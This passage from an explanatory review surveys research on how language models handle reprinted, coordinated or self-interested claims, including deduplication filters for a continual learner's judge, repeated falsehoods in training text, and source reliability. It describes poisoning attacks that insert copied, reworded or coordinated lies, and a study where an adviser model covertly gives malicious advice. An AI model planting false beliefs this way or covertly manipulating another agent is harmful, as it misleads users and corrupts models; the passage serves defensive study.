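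The comparison may somewhat overstate the gains. The prompts for task-only training contained no relayed reports, so some of the improvement may have come simply from seeing such reports in training. The models also had trouble with unfamiliar numbers. When prior probabilities and track records came from outside the training range, Qwen's typical error in responding to new evidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.87, and its probabilities for individual prompts became slightly less accurate.

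In the eight-relay test, each relay quoted the model's own previous answer. Something similar could happen if a blog quoted a chatbot's answer about Tarnbrook's battery and the chatbot later retrieved the blog as evidence. Huang and colleagues also simulated people who repeated a model's answer more often when the model was more confident. Over three rounds with no new evidence, the full training reduced the change in answers by 71 percent for Qwen and 91 percent for Phi.

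All of this depends on the prompt describing which report came from which. Cleo's report lists Ava's as its source and notes that she took no new measurement. The trade magazine's article on Tarnbrook includes neither detail. If a search system wrongly labelled the article as a new test, a well-trained model would count Tarnbrook's result twice, and if it labelled a real test as a relay, the model would discard the result. Huang and colleagues assumed that this information was correct and didn't test the models with missing or false labels.

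### Removing copies before a model learns

Metales and colleagues studied a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new material after its release. A judge model decided which claims the learner could train on. The researchers compared showing the judge every report of a claim with showing it only the earliest report from each chain their software detected.

In the most realistic test, they inserted invented claims into 15,084 real news articles. Each set of claims contained 500 truths and 171 lies. In the copying attack, a lie appeared in one article and ten reprints. In the rewriting attacks, phi4 had reworded an article ten times, either keeping its details or adding invented ones. In the last attack, two separately written articles carried the same lie. The judges accepted these shares of the claims, in percent:

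| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied lies | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Reworded lies | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Coordinated lies | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| Truths | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

With phi4 as the judge, the learner also absorbed fewer of the copied lies about invented people, 16 percent compared with 82 percent before.

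The filter also makes models accept fewer true claims, because accurate news gets reprinted too. Llama 3.2 is much more likely to accept a claim after seeing several copies than after seeing one, so with the copies removed it no longer accepted many true claims. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 percentage points, a loss of nearly a third of those it had been accepting. The rate for phi4 fell by only 2.4 points. The software wrongly merged only a few independent chains, which can't explain Llama's drop.

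Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the attack. The share of falsehoods among the claims Llama accepted fell from 36 to 9 percent when the lies were copies, but rose from 23 to 30 percent when the lies came from coordinated sources, because the filter then removed truths and kept the lies.

The result for copied lies is partly circular. The researchers took the reprints from chains that the same text detector had already found, so it recognised nearly all of them again. In the separate test on edited reprints, the detector missed 8 percent of copies. If it missed copies at that rate here, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent, and the judge would then see two apparent sources. In an earlier simulation that used this miss rate, the share of lies phi4 accepted fell only from 57 percent to 33 percent.

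The results for rewritten articles don't have this problem, because phi4 produced the rewrites without using the detector. But they rely on just 20 sets of rewrites, which the researchers reused for many lies. Inserting the same claim into every article also gave the articles some of the same names, which makes rewrites easier to link. The judge received only the outlet and the sentence containing the claim, so it couldn't use clues from the rest of the article.

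The filter doesn't remove coordinated sources, such as Tarnbrook's two paid reviewers, because their articles aren't copies. The judge therefore receives almost the same evidence with or without the filter.

Replacing the judge with a simple count doesn't solve this. A rule that accepted any claim reported by two separate chains let in only 1 percent of the copied lies but 99 percent of the coordinated ones. It also rejected half the true claims, because only one chain had reported them.

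Filtering out copies also does little to help a judge that accepts the first report it reads. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in the earlier simulation, filtering only reduced the share of lies about invented people that the learner absorbed from 88 to 87 percent. If such a judge read one copy of Tarnbrook's release instead of 240, it would probably still accept the claim.

### Repeated claims in training text

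Without a judge, a model trains on whatever its developer collects. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how repeated falsehoods affect facts a model has already learned. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, written in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic texts. Some statements gave the right answer and others a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille.

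When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the rate was 27 to 33 percent. It passed 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of the statements were false. The paper's abstract suggests the rate was that high whenever 50 to 100 percent of the statements were false, which overstates the effect of an even mix.

These percentages are shares of the statements about particular facts, not of the whole web. The models had also already learned those facts, whereas a model has no prior knowledge of a new product like Tarnbrook's battery. Churina and colleagues did not compare copies with independent reports, so their experiment can't show whether ten reprints change a model more than ten separate investigations would.

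The number of repetitions may matter less when nothing contradicts the claim. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, a learner that trained on every copy absorbed 86 percent of the lies about invented people, compared with 83 percent for one that accepted each claim only once, a difference that could be due to chance. But the learner regularly reviewed claims it had already accepted, so even a claim accepted once could come up several times.

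Developers usually remove duplicates for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 139 million documents in The Pile, a widely used training collection that deliberately repeated some sources, had identical copies. It cites research linking duplication to memorised passages and less efficient training. *SoftDedup* (2024) cites research showing that repetition at some frequencies can seriously harm a model, and proposes giving duplicated data less weight instead of deleting it.

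Later work suggests that removing more duplicates does not always help. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared a collection with a more thoroughly deduplicated version. After one pass through the data, models trained on the original version scored 55.0 on a set of general tests, against 53.3 for the deduplicated version. After ten passes, the deduplicated version was slightly ahead, 49.5 to 49.0. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) argues that the number of copies can be a useful signal of quality and that developers should record it.

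Some developers now give copied documents extra weight. *FineWeb2* reports that its weighting generally improved performance a great deal. *K2-V2* would have included Tarnbrook's release eight times. Web documents with more than 100 duplicates made up only about 0.3 percent of its training mix, but the weighting still multiplies how often each claim in them appears.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, also gives more weight to documents with more copies, but limits the weight of very large groups because they are often spam or boilerplate. It stores the weights separately and lets users keep all the duplicates, labelled by group. A developer could use these labels to count a widely reprinted press release as one document. The benchmark scores that guide these choices measure a model's general ability, so they wouldn't show that it had become too confident in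 a press release's claim about a battery.

### Learning which sources to trust

Developers could also hope that a model will learn from its training text which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that this might happen without direct teaching. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and here a model would learn to take more from text that carries signs of a reliable source.

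Later tests of finished models are discouraging. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given an answer between a third of the true figure and three times it, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their existing reliability ratings.

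A model that had learned to use reliability would move further towards a reliable site's answer than towards an unreliable site's. The models tested did this barely more often than chance, and a site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true answers, but no better at using source reliability. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later models may differ.

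Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source first. They also released about 280,000 questions that developers could use for training, but did not train a model on them. Training on these questions wouldn't teach a model to notice when a reliable newspaper had only reprinted a press release.

An outlet's learned reputation can also distract a model from what an article contains. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested a model that reads both text and images, and found that an outlet's name could outweigh the quality of the evidence in the article. Telling the model to consider only the evidence reduced this effect by 89 percent, so the model could assess the evidence but didn't rely on that assessment unless told to. The same instruction would help with a press release on a respected news site by removing the credit the release gets from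 the site's name alone.

Models may also learn to trust text that merely sounds rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models conflicting estimates from four sources. In one case, a source surveyed 2,400 customers, found that 75 percent had stayed with a company, and gave a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. With that many customers, the margin should be about 1.7 points.

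The models almost always spotted the impossible margin when they reviewed this claim alone, but often overlooked it when they had to combine the four sources. Across all cases, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. A checklist naming the exact errors reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible figures by 0.39, on a scale where 1 means following the source completely, but it also reduced reliance on valid figures by 0.18.

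Pradhan and Goley found that the later stages of training they examined made models better at recognising a suitable method, but didn't teach them to check the numbers. They suggest training on examples where some premises are false and the model has to verify each one. The coded university releases could supply real examples of overstated findings, since each comes with the paper it should match.

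### Training models to consider a speaker's interest

None of the three main methods teaches a model what a speaker stands to gain. Distillation and filtering deal only with repeated claims, and so does removing duplicates from training text. The training by Huang and colleagues comes closest, because it makes a source's track record part of the correct answer. A model should trust a company's next claim less if the company has often been wrong.

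A single accuracy rate can't show a company's bias towards good news. Suppose Tarnbrook has made 20 products. Ten met their target, and it announced success for nine of them and failure for one. The other ten fell short, and it announced success for three and failure for seven. Its statements were right 16 times out of 20. A model that used only this rate would give both kinds of announcement a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The correct ratios are 0.9/0.3 = 3 for an announcement of success and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for an admission of failure. A developer training a model to weigh self-interested claims could keep separate records for favourable and unfavourable statements and calculate the probabilities from those.

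Research on how models respond to a speaker's motives has mostly tested models without retraining them. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models take account of a speaker's incentives, for example in a sales pitch. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did this well in controlled tests but did worse with more realistic material such as online advertising.

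Robinson and colleagues gave six newer models tasks such as choosing the best deal from real marketplace listings, one of which was a scam. Another model offered advice without revealing its aim. With no advice, the models succeeded about 71 percent of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and malicious advice cut it to about 31 percent. Yet when asked to rate the advice before acting, the models generally scored harmful suggestions negatively and helpful ones positively.

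The researchers therefore built software that uses those ratings. The model rates how much each suggestion would help with the task, from −1 to 1, and the software uses Bayesian reasoning to update an estimate of whether the adviser is useful. It then weighs that estimate against the model's own ability to decide whether to follow the advice. This restored performance under malicious advice to roughly its original level and kept most of the benefit of good advice, though the tests covered only 24 tasks.

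This approach works when a model can evaluate the advice on its own. It can compare a suspicious listing with three others, but it can't determine from Tarnbrook's release how much capacity the battery will have after 5,000 charges. For a claim like that, the model would have nothing reliable to learn from until someone outside the company had tested the battery.
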